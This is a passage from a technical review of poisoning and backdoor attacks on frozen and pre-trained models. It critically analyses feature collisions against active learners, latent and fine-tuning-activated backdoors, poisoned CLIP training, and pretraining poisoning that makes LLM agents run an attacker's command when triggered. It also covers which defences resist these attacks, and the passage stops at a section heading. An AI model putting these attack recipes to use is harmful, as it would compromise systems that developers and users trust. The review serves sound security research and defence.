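An ordinary uncertain image stops being uncertain once somebody has labelled it and the model has learned from it. That doesn't work here. Suppose the annotator has labelled $n$ of the poisoned images, and $n_k$ of them belong to class $k$. The head has to give them all the same probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, so their total loss is

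$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k \ln p_k$$

which is lowest when $p_k = n_k / n$. If the classes are equally common among the poisons, the best the head can do is to give each class a probability of $1/K$. All three uncertainty formulas rate that as the most uncertain output possible, so any of them puts these images first. The labels are all correct, and the more of them the user pays for, the more firmly they establish that this point could be anything.

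The calculation applies once there are labels from many classes. After only one label, say "horse", a flexible head could confidently classify every image at the collision point as "horse", and the learner would then stop selecting them. The choice of $\mu$ helps to prevent this. Müller and Böttinger used the zero vector and found that it worked better than a vector of ones or the average features of the data. They explain that the search converges more easily, and that clean images almost never have such features, so the head's predictions for them are uncertain from the start.

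With a one-layer head there is a further reason. The head computes its class scores as $Wz + c$, and at $z = 0$ the weights $W$ drop out:

$$W \cdot 0 + c = c$$

Only the constants $c$ are left, one for each class. They are the same for every image in the pool, so raising the constant for "horse" very far would worsen the head's predictions on other images. As long as the constants stay roughly equal, every class gets a probability close to one in ten.

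Because the extractor is frozen, the collision also survives every round of retraining, which ALA's poison mostly did not.

Müller and Böttinger trained a head on 20 clean seed labels, then selected 500 more examples by entropy, using stored labels instead of an annotator. The attacker had added 500 poisoned examples to the pool, 50 from each of ten classes. They tested on CIFAR-10, STL-10 (photographs of similar objects at 96 by 96 pixels) and recordings of ten spoken commands. They extracted features with ResNet-50 for the images and YAMNet, a public audio network, for the recordings. Making one poisoned example took one to two minutes on an ordinary processor, so a full set would take 10 to 16 hours.

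In the table, the last column is the number of the 500 purchased labels that went to clean examples.

| Data | Head | Accuracy without poison | Accuracy with poison | Poison selection rate | Clean labels bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | One layer | 86.2% | 34.7% | 100% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | One layer | 43.2% | 26.7% | 100% | 0 |
| Spoken commands | One layer | 25.2% | 14.3% | 100% | 0 |
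| STL-10 | Two layers | 84.4% | 70.0% | 86.0% | 70 |
| CIFAR-10 | Two layers | 42.8% | 34.1% | 83.2% | 84 |
| Spoken commands | Two layers | 26.3% | 14.1% | 99.8% | 1 |

A learner choosing at random would have picked about 13% of the poison on STL-10 and under 2% on the other two datasets. The attack therefore clearly steered the selection, even though Müller and Böttinger report no repeated runs. The selection rate was also the highest in any of these experiments on deep networks, although the attacker knew nothing about the head.

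### How the poison lowers accuracy

The fall from 86.2% to 34.7% on STL-10 is the result people quote, and by far the largest of the six. Müller and Böttinger attribute the drops to identical features with different labels, which they say will break any head. A simpler explanation, that the learner used its budget on examples it learned nothing from, fits the numbers at least as well.

In a one-layer head, an example changes the weights in proportion to its features. If $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities and $y$ the correct answer, written as a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, then the gradient of the loss is

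$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = (p - y)\, z^{\top}$$

At $z = 0$ this is zero, so an exact collision at the zero vector can't corrupt the weights, and the head should be about as good as one trained on the 20 seeds alone. The last column of the table is consistent with this. With the two-layer head, the learner acquired 70 clean labels on STL-10 and kept an accuracy of 70%. On the spoken commands it acquired only one clean label and did no better than with the one-layer head. The second layer may protect a model mainly by making the learner slightly less likely to select poison.

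This can't be the full explanation, because the collisions were not exact. The search reduced its loss to between 0.2% and 2% of the starting value, which leaves small differences in the features that the head can learn from. Training also used early stopping, and 500 examples that no head can fit may have ended it too soon. The accuracy of a head trained on only the 20 seeds would show how much of the damage is waste, but Müller and Böttinger don't report it.

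If waste is the main effect, the attacker needs about one poisoned example for each label they want to waste. Here there were 500 poisoned examples and a budget of 500 labels, so a selection rate of 100% meant that all of the new labels went to poisoned examples, which made up 96% of the final training set. With 50 poisoned examples and the same budget, at least 450 labels would have gone to clean data, and the accuracy would probably have fallen only slightly. Müller and Böttinger did not test smaller amounts of poison. But 500 examples are enough because the budget is small, and an attacker who can add files to a public collection may not find adding 500 much harder than adding 50.

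The results on two of the three datasets also give little evidence of how the attack affects a useful model. An accuracy of 25% on ten spoken words is not much better than the 10% expected from guessing, and is too low to deploy. The 43% on CIFAR-10 is also strangely low. Schwarzschild and colleagues' frozen ResNet-18 reached 80% with 2,500 labels. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, reached 93% with a ResNet-50 head trained on all 50,000. They first enlarged the images to 224 by 224 pixels, whereas Müller and Böttinger seem to have used them at 32 by 32. The extra labels explain part of the gap, but poor use of the extractor probably explains much of it. STL-10 is therefore the only dataset where the attack ruined a useful model.

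They describe the poison as hard for annotators to detect, based on four example pairs and a set of published recordings, but they didn't test this with people. The claim is more believable here than for ALA's stripes, because each poisoned image comes from a different photograph and no visible pattern needs to repeat across them.

Müller and Böttinger assume that the attacker doesn't know the acquisition function, but they tested only entropy. The diversity-based functions should resist this attack quite well. After selecting one poisoned example, Coreset would skip the other 499 because their features are nearly identical. BALD might resist it too. Once the model had learned from the labels that the collision point was a mixture, its repeated runs should all predict that mixture, and the BALD score should fall. An attacker could respond by spreading the poison over many collision points.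 An experiment could easily test these predictions, which are based on how the functions work.

### Fine-tuning the extractor

Müller and Böttinger also found a defence. When they trained the extractor $f$ together with the head instead of freezing it, the effect of the poison disappeared completely, though they give no figures. As in Shafahi and colleagues' experiment, the network can presumably move each poisoned image back among its own class, where it acts as extra training data with a correct label.

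They don't consider fine-tuning a satisfactory defence, because it still risks overfitting and takes more computation, which are the usual reasons for freezing the model. An active learner also starts with too few labels to fine-tune, so an attacker can exploit the frozen model in the early rounds.

A determined attacker might also succeed when the model is fine-tuned. A 2018 attack did this by blending a faint copy of the target into the poison examples, but it is unclear whether a similar method could keep misleading an active learner.

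A cheaper remedy, which Müller and Böttinger didn't try, may be to change the extractor. The annotator's labels are correct, and the collision exists only in the features of one public model. A user who noticed that accuracy had stopped improving could run the same 520 examples through a different extractor, where a horse and a ship would probably have different features again, and keep most of the value of the labels they had paid for. In the benchmark, even the best attack succeeded less than 10% of the time on a different CIFAR-10 extractor, which suggests that this would often work. An attacker could defeat this remedy by preparing the poison on several public models.

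### Later attacks on frozen extractors

Nobody seems to have published a replication of Müller and Böttinger's experiment, and later work has moved in other directions. Zhi and colleagues presented ALA as the first framework to exploit the acquisition function, although Müller and Böttinger had done so four years earlier with an attacker who needed to know much less about the victim. Feature collisions are still used as a standard threat. *SAGE* (2026) proposes a way to clean poisoned training data and tests it against feature collision and *Bullseye Polytope*. It still assumes that the attacker knows the victim's pre-trained extractor.

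The closest successor is the attack by Lu and colleagues. They also try to lower overall accuracy through a frozen extractor that has not been tampered with, but they don't use active learning, so every poisoned image goes straight into training. Because their poison can't displace clean data, it has to damage the classification head.

They start by choosing the result they want, a set of head weights $\hat{w}$ that performs badly. Training settles where the pushes from all the examples cancel out, so they look for poisoned features that balance the clean data at exactly that point:

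$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(\text{clean};\, \hat{w}) + \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(\text{poison};\, \hat{w}) = 0$$

Then they search for ordinary-looking images with those features, using the same kind of formula as *Poison Frogs*. The images keep their original labels.

On CIFAR-10, adding 1,500 poisoned images to 50,000 clean ones reduced accuracy from 93.0% to 71.5%. With a looser limit on how much the images could change, accuracy fell to 59.6%. Skipping the intermediate step and adjusting the pixels directly under similar limits reduced accuracy by only 4.4 points. Removing the limits reduced it by 39 points but turned the images into meaningless noise. Even in the successful version, about a tenth of the poisoned images were clear outliers in the size of their pixel values.

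A 3% share of poison, far less than the 96% in Müller and Böttinger's training set, lowered the model's accuracy by over 20 points. But this attacker knows all the labelled data and uses it to calculate the balance. An outsider who poisons an active learner's pool can't do that, because the learner has not yet chosen which examples to label.

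## Experiments with a compromised pre-trained model

Feature-collision attacks exploit an unaltered extractor, so the attacker has to alter images and get them into the training set. An attacker who controls the extractor can skip both steps. The resulting model has a backdoor even though the user trains its head on clean, correctly labelled data.

As before, the head sees only an image's features. Let $f'$ be the altered extractor, $r$ an ordinary photograph of the class the attacker has chosen, and $x \oplus e$ an image $x$ with the trigger $e$ added. The attacker wants

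$$f'(x \oplus e) \approx f'(r) \quad \text{for every image } x$$

By the same bound as for feature collisions, a linear head that places $r$ far enough inside the target class must then place $x \oplus e$ there too. Every image with the trigger collides with the target class, whereas *Poison Frogs* made one doctored image collide with one target. The user's pool and labels contain no poison, so inspecting them for it would not reveal the attack.

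An acquisition function can't prevent this attack, because the head learns from the altered features no matter which examples the user labels. However, the main experiments didn't use active learning, and the users in them usually had thousands of labels.

### Attaching a trigger to features

A user who adapts a pre-trained model replaces its final layer with one for their own classes. This destroys an ordinary backdoor, which links the trigger to one of the old classes. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem with what they call a latent backdoor, which links the trigger to features in an inner layer.

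Suppose a company plans to adapt a public model that recognises celebrities so that it recognises employees. The attacker wants the finished system to mistake anyone wearing a certain sticker for one particular employee. The attacker takes the clean celebrity model, adds a temporary class for that employee and retrains it on a few photographs of them. Next, the attacker computes a pattern for a small square, covering 4% of the image, that makes other people's features at layer $K$ resemble the employee's. The attacker then adjusts the model's weights to bring the features closer still, by minimising

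$$\ell\big(y, F(x)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(F^{K}(x \oplus e),\, \phi\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss on a clean image $x$ with label $y$, and $F^K$ gives the features at layer $K$. $\phi$ is the employee's typical features, $D$ measures the difference between two sets of features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that difference. Finally, the attacker restores the original final layer, which removes the temporary class.

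The published model has no class for the employee, so nobody can discover the backdoor by checking which classes the model predicts. The company completes the backdoor itself when it adds the employee as a class and trains the new final layer to recognise those features.

Yao and colleagues tested this attack on handwritten digits, traffic signs, faces and irises, with user datasets of 3,650 to 30,000 images. With at most 50 pictures of the target, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time on digits and 100% on the other three. With a single picture, average success ranged from 46.6% on digits to 92.4% on faces. The attack needed the computed pattern, since random patterns succeeded less than 20% of the time on traffic signs.

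They describe the accuracy of the infected models as comparable to that of clean ones. This holds for three tasks, but on faces accuracy fell from 97.4% to 91.8%, which more than triples the number of errors.

Their smallest test most resembles a small labelling project. Eight volunteers from the lab photographed their own irises with their phones, giving a training set of 160 images. The attacker had five pictures of the target, cropped from headshots found online. The attack succeeded 90.8% of the time, or 77.1% with only one picture. Guessing among eight people would succeed 12.5% of the time.

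The attacker has to choose the target before the user has built anything, but can hedge by planting several backdoors. In a test with nine political leaders, the attack's success rate stayed close to 100% with up to three targets and fell to 60% with all nine.

The attack also depends on which layers the user retrains, because new weights before layer $K$ change the features the trigger produces. The attacker can influence this choice by recommending in the model's instructions which layers to freeze. Such a recommendation would look normal, since tutorials from Google and Facebook suggested retraining only the last layer, as Yao and colleagues point out.

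### Planting a backdoor without labels

Many newer extractors learn from unlabelled images, and an attacker can tamper with them without any labelled data either. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, start from a clean extractor $f$, a collection of unlabelled images and one reference photograph $r$ of the target class. They produce the altered extractor $f'$ by minimising the sum of three terms, each averaged over the unlabelled images $x$ where it depends on them:

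$$L_0 = -\,s\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(r)\big)$$

$$L_1 = -\,s\big(f'(r),\, f(r)\big)$$

$$L_2 = -\,s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

The function $s$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction. $L_0$ pulls the features of every triggered image towards those of the reference photograph. $L_1$ keeps the reference photograph's features where they were, so that the user's head will still classify it correctly. $L_2$ does the same for all clean images, so that the altered extractor is as useful as the original.

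Jia and colleagues removed each term in turn to see what it contributed. They had pre-trained the extractor on CIFAR-10, and the user trained a head on the 5,000 labelled images of STL-10. Accuracy with the clean extractor was 76.1%.

| Term removed | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 99.7% |
| $L_0$ (triggered images match the reference) | 76.5% | 9.5% |
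| $L_1$ (reference keeps its features) | 75.9% | 59.2% |
| $L_2$ (clean images keep their features) | 50.1% | 9.1% |

Removing $L_2$ ruined the backdoor as well as the accuracy. Jia and colleagues explain that the less accurate head misclassified the reference photograph, so moving triggered images next to it no longer put them in the target class.

The same weakness appeared when they changed the photograph. Of three pictures of trucks from the internet, one gave a 99.7% success rate, another 11.6% and the third 0.2%, because the user's classification head recognised only the first as a truck. Using all three together gave 99.2%. A head trained on a few hundred labels makes more mistakes, so an attacker targeting a small project would probably want several reference photographs.

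Across six combinations of datasets, the attack succeeded between 95.0% and 99.7% of the time, and the user's accuracy usually changed by less than a percentage point. The success rates on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, overstate the attack's effect, because the attacker's chosen digit was the most common one and clean models already assigned 38% to 46% of the triggered images to it.

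These users had at least 5,000 labels, but another experiment suggests that having fewer would not have protected them. It used CLIP, a public model from OpenAI that was trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP can classify images without any labelled examples, known as zero-shot classification, by comparing an image's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a truck". Jia and colleagues planted a backdoor in CLIP's image extractor using only the training images of CIFAR-10. On three datasets, zero-shot classifiers built on it gave the attacker's chosen label to at least 99.8% of images containing the trigger. Only the STL-10 classifier was accurate enough to use, at 92.8%, compared with 94.6% before the attack.

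The trigger was a white square covering about 10% of a small image or 5% of a larger one. An annotator would surely notice it, but the attacker adds it only to images that the finished model will classify, so annotators never see it. An attacker who supplies the extractor therefore mostly avoids the difficulty of making a trigger faint, which shaped Double-Cross and ALA.

### A backdoor that fine-tuning activates

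Retraining the whole extractor was a good defence against latent backdoors. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed for users who do this. The published model looks harmless, but the user's fine-tuning on clean data makes the backdoor work.

The attacker has to guess what kind of task the user has, and needs a dataset of the same kind that includes the target class. For example, someone targeting a pneumonia detector could collect public chest X-rays.

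The attacker first makes several copies of the clean model, usually ten, and fine-tunes each one on this dataset to imitate what users might do. The attacker then searches for a faint pattern $\delta$, changing no pixel by more than 8 out of 255, that fools the fine-tuned copies but not the original:

$$\min_{\delta} \; -\ln\big(1 - p_0(c \mid x + \delta)\big) \;-\; \frac{2}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p_k(c \mid x + \delta)$$

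Here $c$ is the target class, $p_0$ is the original model's probability for it, and $p_k$ is the probability from the $k$-th of $K$ copies. The search averages over images $x$. The first term grows if the original model starts to predict the target class, and the second shrinks as the copies start to predict it.

In the second stage, the attacker adds the trigger and the false label $c$ to 5% of the examples in the dataset and trains the model on it. The model learns the backdoor and the real task together. Two further loss terms keep it close to the original model, so it still performs well on the task it was published for.

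The third stage hides the backdoor. The attacker continues training with a penalty on triggered images:

$$\max\Big(0,\; 2 + z_c - \max_{k \neq c} z_k\Big)$$

The $z$ values are the scores the model gives each class before it converts them to probabilities. If the target class scores 5 and the best other class scores 4, the penalty is 3. The penalty reaches zero only when some other class scores at least 2 higher than the target class. The trigger then no longer produces the target class, and the attacker publishes the model.

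In the main test, the user fine-tuned every layer on 18,944 clean satellite images in 45 classes. With a ResNet-50 extractor, the trigger produced the target class, "parking lot", 0.01% of the time before fine-tuning and 87.1% afterwards. Accuracy on clean images was 92.9%. With CLIP, the trigger's success rate rose from 6.1% to 60.4%, though it varied a lot between runs.

Even an inspector who knew the exact trigger could try it on the published model and see nothing wrong. Two standard backdoor scanners also missed the hidden backdoors in all five ResNet-50 models, although a scanner made for CLIP caught all five CLIP models.

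The 0.01% figure is weaker evidence that the backdoor is hidden than it seems. Before fine-tuning, the model classified only 2.1% of clean satellite images correctly, which is about what guessing among 45 classes would give. A model that can't recognise a parking lot will rarely predict one for any reason, so its predictions reveal little about how its features respond to the trigger. A better check would be to freeze the published extractor, train a head on it and then try the trigger. Jin and colleagues don't report this test. It would also show whether training only a head activates the backdoor, which is what matters most to people with few labels.

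It is also unclear why fine-tuning reactivates the backdoor. Jin and colleagues prove bounds on how far fine-tuning can move the model, but say that these don't explain the reactivation. Their best clue is that, among models saved at different points in the second stage, those that had learned the real task better before the backdoor was hidden had higher attack success after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.54. They suggest that the backdoor comes to share features with the real task, so fine-tuning doesn't erase it.

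Some of the attack's success may also come from the trigger alone. The attacker designs it to fool clean models after fine-tuning, so it might also fool a model built on an unpoisoned extractor, but the paper doesn't report a success rate for that case. Poisoning the extractor does seem to have mattered on the satellite images, where the success rate fell from 99.6% to zero when the user's data included clean, correctly labelled copies of every image the attacker had poisoned.

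The evidence is less convincing on SVHN. The new attack's success rate stayed between 55% and 62% whether the attacker had poisoned 1% or 20% of the dataset, and two older attacks did about as well.

The attack also fails if the attacker guesses the user's data badly. Jin and colleagues measured how often the trigger made the model classify an image from another class as the target class. When the user and the attacker had different collections of satellite images, this rate was still 87.5% with ResNet-50. But when the attacker prepared for photographed house numbers and the user had handwritten digits, it fell from 45.2% to 0.04%, although both datasets contain the same ten digits.

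### Poisoning the images an extractor learns from

These attackers all had to persuade users to download their version of a model. An attacker who can alter only the pre-training data doesn't have to, because an honest company publishes the model, but this attacker has much less control over what the model learns.

CLIP and similar models use contrastive learning, which trains an image extractor and a text extractor together so that an image gets features similar to those of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other captions. The image-caption pairs come from the web, usually with no human review.

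In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked a model by adding photographs with misleading captions to its training data. To make the model mistake one particular photograph for a basketball, they added copies of it with captions that mention basketballs. For a backdoor, they put a small checkerboard patch on many different photographs and gave those basketball captions too.

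The attacker has to pair the same photograph with many different captions. Training can bring an image and a caption closer by moving the features of either one, but moving the caption's features doesn't help the attacker control the image extractor. When one photograph appears with many captions, the easiest way to fit them all is to move the photograph's features.

The experiments used models trained on about 3 million captioned images. With only three poisoned pairs, the models assigned the chosen photograph to one chosen class out of 1,000 about 40% of the time. In a dataset of 15 million, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded about 20% of the time. The backdoor needed more poisoned data, and worked about half the time in zero-shot classification with 300 patched images, or 0.01% of the smaller dataset.

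Carlini and Terzis also trained heads on the poisoned extractors, using 50,000 labelled images, or about 50 per class. The attack on a single photograph worked on these heads whenever it worked in zero-shot classification, but the backdoor sometimes worked only in zero-shot classification. They don't explain the difference. A likely reason is that the attacker's captions pull the features of triggered images towards the text features for "basketball", which a zero-shot classifier uses directly. A head instead learns its boundary from real photographs, and the features of triggered images may not be close enough to those of real basketballs.

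*Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a review, traces several later attacks, including ones with optimised triggers, back to this work. It argues that defences can't rely on checking labels, because the attack changes the features.

Some extractors learn from images without captions. Training takes two random crops of each image and makes their features similar, on the assumption that both show the same thing. Earlier attackers pasted the trigger onto images of the target class, so that one crop might contain the trigger and the other the object. This attack worked less well than *BadEncoder*, and *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) aims to explain why.

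Let $u$ be the features of a reference picture, scaled to length 1, and $v$ those of a picture with the trigger. They split $v$ into a part along $u$, of length $\alpha$, and a remainder $v_\perp$ at a right angle to it. The cosine similarity is then

$$\cos(v, u) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \lVert v_\perp \rVert^2}}$$

An attacker can raise this similarity by increasing $\alpha$ or by shrinking $v_\perp$. For a picture of a panda with a trigger in the corner, $v_\perp$ contains most of the panda's features. If $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $v_\perp$ has length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Halving $v_\perp$ to 0.4 while keeping $\alpha$ fixed raises it to 0.83. *BadEncoder* both increases $\alpha$ and shrinks $v_\perp$, because it trains on triggered pictures of many kinds of objects. The earlier poisoning attacks put the trigger only on pictures of the target class, so the extractor never learned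 to ignore the features of other classes, such as the panda's, when the trigger was present.

The Noisy Alignment attack joins two images into one. One half shows the target class, and the other shows an unrelated image with the trigger in the middle. When one random crop falls in each half, training makes the model represent the unrelated image with the trigger more like the target class. Chen and colleagues proved that, under a simplified model of random cropping, the crops fall this way most often when the halves are equal squares with no gap between them.

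The experiments used ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with about 650 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the data. The user froze the extractor and trained a linear head. The table compares attack success rates for four contrastive learning methods.

| Pre-training method | Noisy Alignment | Best earlier poisoning attack | *BadEncoder* (attacker controls training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 84.8% | 55.1% | 97.1% |
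| BYOL | 71.4% | 77.6% | 98.4% |
| SimSiam | 97.1% | 51.2% | 94.2% |
| SimCLR | 64.8% | 51.0% | 95.1% |

The earlier attack that did better on BYOL uses a trigger that already resembles the target class, so the trigger also works on many clean models. Adjusting for this reduces the attack's success rate from 77.6% to 47.1%.

Chen and colleagues also confirmed that the attack depends on random crops. When they pre-trained without them, the attack's success rate fell from 82.3% to 0.9%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 66.1% to 36.1%. A company that trains extractors would be unlikely to accept that loss to stop an attack it might never face.

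When the attack was extended to captioned images, poisoning 250 of 50,000 pairs gave a success rate above 90%. However, one of the models trained from scratch on this small dataset reached only 16.2% accuracy, so the result is weak evidence that the attack would work on extractors good enough for people to download.

### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

The poisoned share of the pre-training data may be the wrong measure of how hard these attacks are. An attacker who must poison 0.1% of the data needs far more documents for a large model, because large models train on more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

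Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models generally got more text, in proportion to their size. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. The researchers suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the dilution.

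Gibberish is a simple behaviour and easy to notice. The researchers also tested a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German, by further training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor.

The most harmful behaviour the researchers tested was complying with dangerous requests that the model would otherwise refuse. They planted it by poisoning the fine-tuning data, not the pre-training data. The experiments therefore don't show that 250 poisoned web documents can make a finished assistant dangerous.

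The result may not apply to images either. In Carlini and Terzis's tests, 15 poisoned pairs among 15 million were less effective than three among 3 million, so dilution seems to have mattered. But the two collections also differed in content, and the comparison involved attacks that cause errors on single photographs rather than backdoors.

### Following a backdoor through later training

After pre-training, language models usually go through several more stages of training before anyone uses them. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to a backdoor at each stage. They built agents that carry out a user's requests by running commands on a computer, and the backdoor made an agent download and run a program the attacker had chosen.

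They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They poisoned at most 0.1% of this text and used only clean data in all later training.

They compared two kinds of poison. Demonstrations imitated conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations were ordinary-looking documents, such as notes on a software change, that stated that the trigger calls for the command.

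They also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of unusual characters, which the attacker would have to get to the agent, for example through a web page it reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a request from someone at that company without any action by the attacker.

In later training, the models learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could check. The table gives the results for the largest model with declarations as poison. Each figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command.

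| Trigger | After example answers | After preference pairs | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The attack's success rate was low straight after pre-training, because the models had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. The developer's first stage of clean training taught them this format and so activated the backdoor, as happens with latent backdoors. The two later stages barely weakened it.

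The 32 attempts make these figures look high. If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of producing the command, the share of prompts with at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{32}$$

This equals 92.7% when $p$ is about 7.9%. If some prompts work better than others, the average chance per attempt must be higher than that, but how much higher can't be worked out from the 92.7% alone. Hu and colleagues argue that the measure is appropriate because an attacker gets many chances and needs only one success. That's reasonable for a command that hands over control of a computer, but comparing the measure directly with the success rates for images would be misleading, because each image gets only one attempt.

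Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. In the largest model, demonstrations had a success rate of only 3.2% with the file path and zero with the rare string. Hu and colleagues think that clean conversations overwrite an imitated reply more easily than something the model has learned as a fact. Larger models were also more vulnerable. With declarations and the file path, the success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Three sizes are too few to predict what happens in models hundreds of times larger.

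The controls support the claim that the poison caused this behaviour. Models trained without poison never produced the command, and without a trigger, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. On general tests after pre-training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

This backdoor needed much more poison than the gibberish did. Hu and colleagues tested smaller amounts of poison on the largest model with the rare string. When 0.0005% of the text was poisoned, or 2,500 documents, the success rate was 1.4%. At 0.1%, which is about half a million documents by the same ratio, one run reached 20.0% after all the training. The exact figures mean little, because these are single runs and 0.01% gave only 0.8%, less than the smaller amount did. Still, ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues used left only a weak backdoor. A few hundred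 documents may be enough for a crude effect in a pre-trained model, but a specific command that survives later training seems to take more.

### Which kinds of retraining remove a backdoor

The image experiments cover everything from using an extractor with no training at all to retraining every layer.

| Attack | What the user trained | User's labelled images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
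| *BadEncoder* in CLIP | Nothing (zero-shot) | 0 | 99.8% to 100% |
| *BadEncoder* | Head only | 5,000 | 99.7% |
| Latent backdoor, irises | Only layers after the backdoor | 160 | 90.8% |
| Latent backdoor, faces | Last two of 16 layers | About 6,000 | 100% |
| Latent backdoor, faces | Also layers before the backdoor | About 6,000 | 0% |
| *Poison-then-Hide*, satellite images | All layers | 18,944 | 87.1% |

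Freezing the extractor preserves a backdoor an attacker has built into it, however much clean labelled data is used to train the head. More labels could help only by changing the head, and a better head may even help the attacker, because it is more likely to classify the reference photographs correctly.

Partial fine-tuning helps against a backdoor if it includes early enough layers. Yao and colleagues planted their backdoor at the 14th of 16 layers. Retraining any earlier layer reduced the attack's success rate to zero, but a user can't tell which layer the backdoor is in. Retraining more layers on the same data also made the face model less accurate. Backdoors they planted in earlier layers worked much less well, though an attacker with more data and computing power might do better.

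Full fine-tuning also defeated the latent backdoor when Jin and colleagues repeated that attack on satellite images. The attack succeeded 2.3% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Their own attack survived full fine-tuning, and in one run it also survived LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. In that run, the user trained only 2.5% of the weights, and the trigger worked 55.0% of the time.

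These experiments don't establish how much clean data a user needs to remove a backdoor. Yao and colleagues removed their backdoor with about 6,000 images but didn't try fewer. Jin and colleagues' attack still succeeded about 55% of the time on SVHN after the user had fine-tuned on roughly 600,000 images, 200 times as many as the attacker had used. The design of the attack evidently matters more than the amount of data, at least over this range.

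For someone with 500 labels, full fine-tuning might remove an older kind of backdoor as well as stopping feature collisions, and it doesn't always reduce accuracy. But it could also activate a backdoor like Jin and colleagues', and they didn't test whether a few hundred examples are enough to do that.

### Lowering accuracy through the extractor

In none of these experiments did the attackers try to lower a user's general accuracy through a tampered extractor. They wanted backdoors or single errors, and treated any loss of accuracy as a risk of discovery. The closest result is an unintended loss of 26 percentage points when Jia and colleagues left out the term that preserves clean features. An attacker who was trying to reduce accuracy could presumably do more damage.

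Such an attacker would have trouble keeping users, who compare public models and would choose another one. A more practical aim would be to reduce accuracy on one task while preserving it on the standard tests. The latent backdoor in the face model reduced the user's accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, and a user with a few hundred labels might easily blame a drop of that size on too little data. Switching to a second extractor, the remedy suggested above for feature collisions, would expose the difference in accuracy here too.

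## Tests of defences that select or filter the data

The user can defend against poison in the pool or the labels by changing which examples the annotator labels, or by discarding suspicious examples before training. A filter that runs after labelling can also compare each example with its label, but the user has already paid to label the examples it discards. Cleaning the data can't repair a compromised extractor.

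Some defences that select or filter the data need hundreds of labels known to be correct, which may be more than a small project's whole labelling budget. Most tests also use an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, so they don't show how well it works against one who does.

### Checking labels during active learning

Mixing selection rules is one defence at the selection step, and it worked for linear classifiers. *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks* (Lin, Luley and Xiong, 2021) proposed a more elaborate one for deep networks. It groups the unlabelled images into clusters and sends the annotator the images in each cluster whose features are farthest from those of any labelled image. It then also trains on adversarial examples, which are copies of the labelled images altered just enough to fool the current model. These copies need no extra labels, and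 the size of the alteration also measures uncertainty, since the model is least sure of the images that take the smallest change to fool it.

The user also keeps a secret set of labelled images and measures accuracy on it every round. If accuracy falls by more than a threshold, three other people relabel the newest images. The user discards any image the three disagree about, and trusts an annotator less if all three contradict that annotator's label. People label CIFAR-10 images with about 94% accuracy, so all three will almost never be wrong together. But all three will be right only about 83% of the time ($0.939^3$), so the user would discard about one clean image in six at each check.

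The test used only two CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes and frogs, with 3,000 training images and simulated annotators. Ten annotators made mistakes 5% of the time, and an eleventh deliberately labelled aeroplanes as frogs. With random selection and no checks, accuracy stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing, even after all 3,000 labels. The new method reached 89% with about a third of the labels.

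The baseline's fall to 50%, which is no better than guessing, is hard to explain. If the eleven annotators shared the work equally, only about 14% of the aeroplane labels were wrong. In *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (Horváth, Sintorn and Singh, 2026), an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 with a quarter of the labels wrong still reached about 75% on all ten classes. That network had far more training images, but the baseline's fall to guessing suggests that something else went wrong. The two methods also differed in selection, extra training data and relabelling, so the test can't show which of these helped. Even without a malicious annotator, the new method needed an average of 572 labels to reach 89%, against 1,186 for random selection.

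Lin and colleagues also added feature-collision poison to the pool. Their method then needed half as many labels as random selection to reach about the same accuracy. But feature collisions barely affect overall accuracy, so this result doesn't show whether the method protected the targets. The accuracy check would probably never trigger for the same reason. Relabelling wouldn't help either, because the labels are already correct.

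The paper doesn't report the size of the secret set, and it includes no test against an attacker who knew about the checks. Such an attacker could mislabel few enough images per round to keep the drop in accuracy below the threshold.

### "Robust active learning" usually means something else

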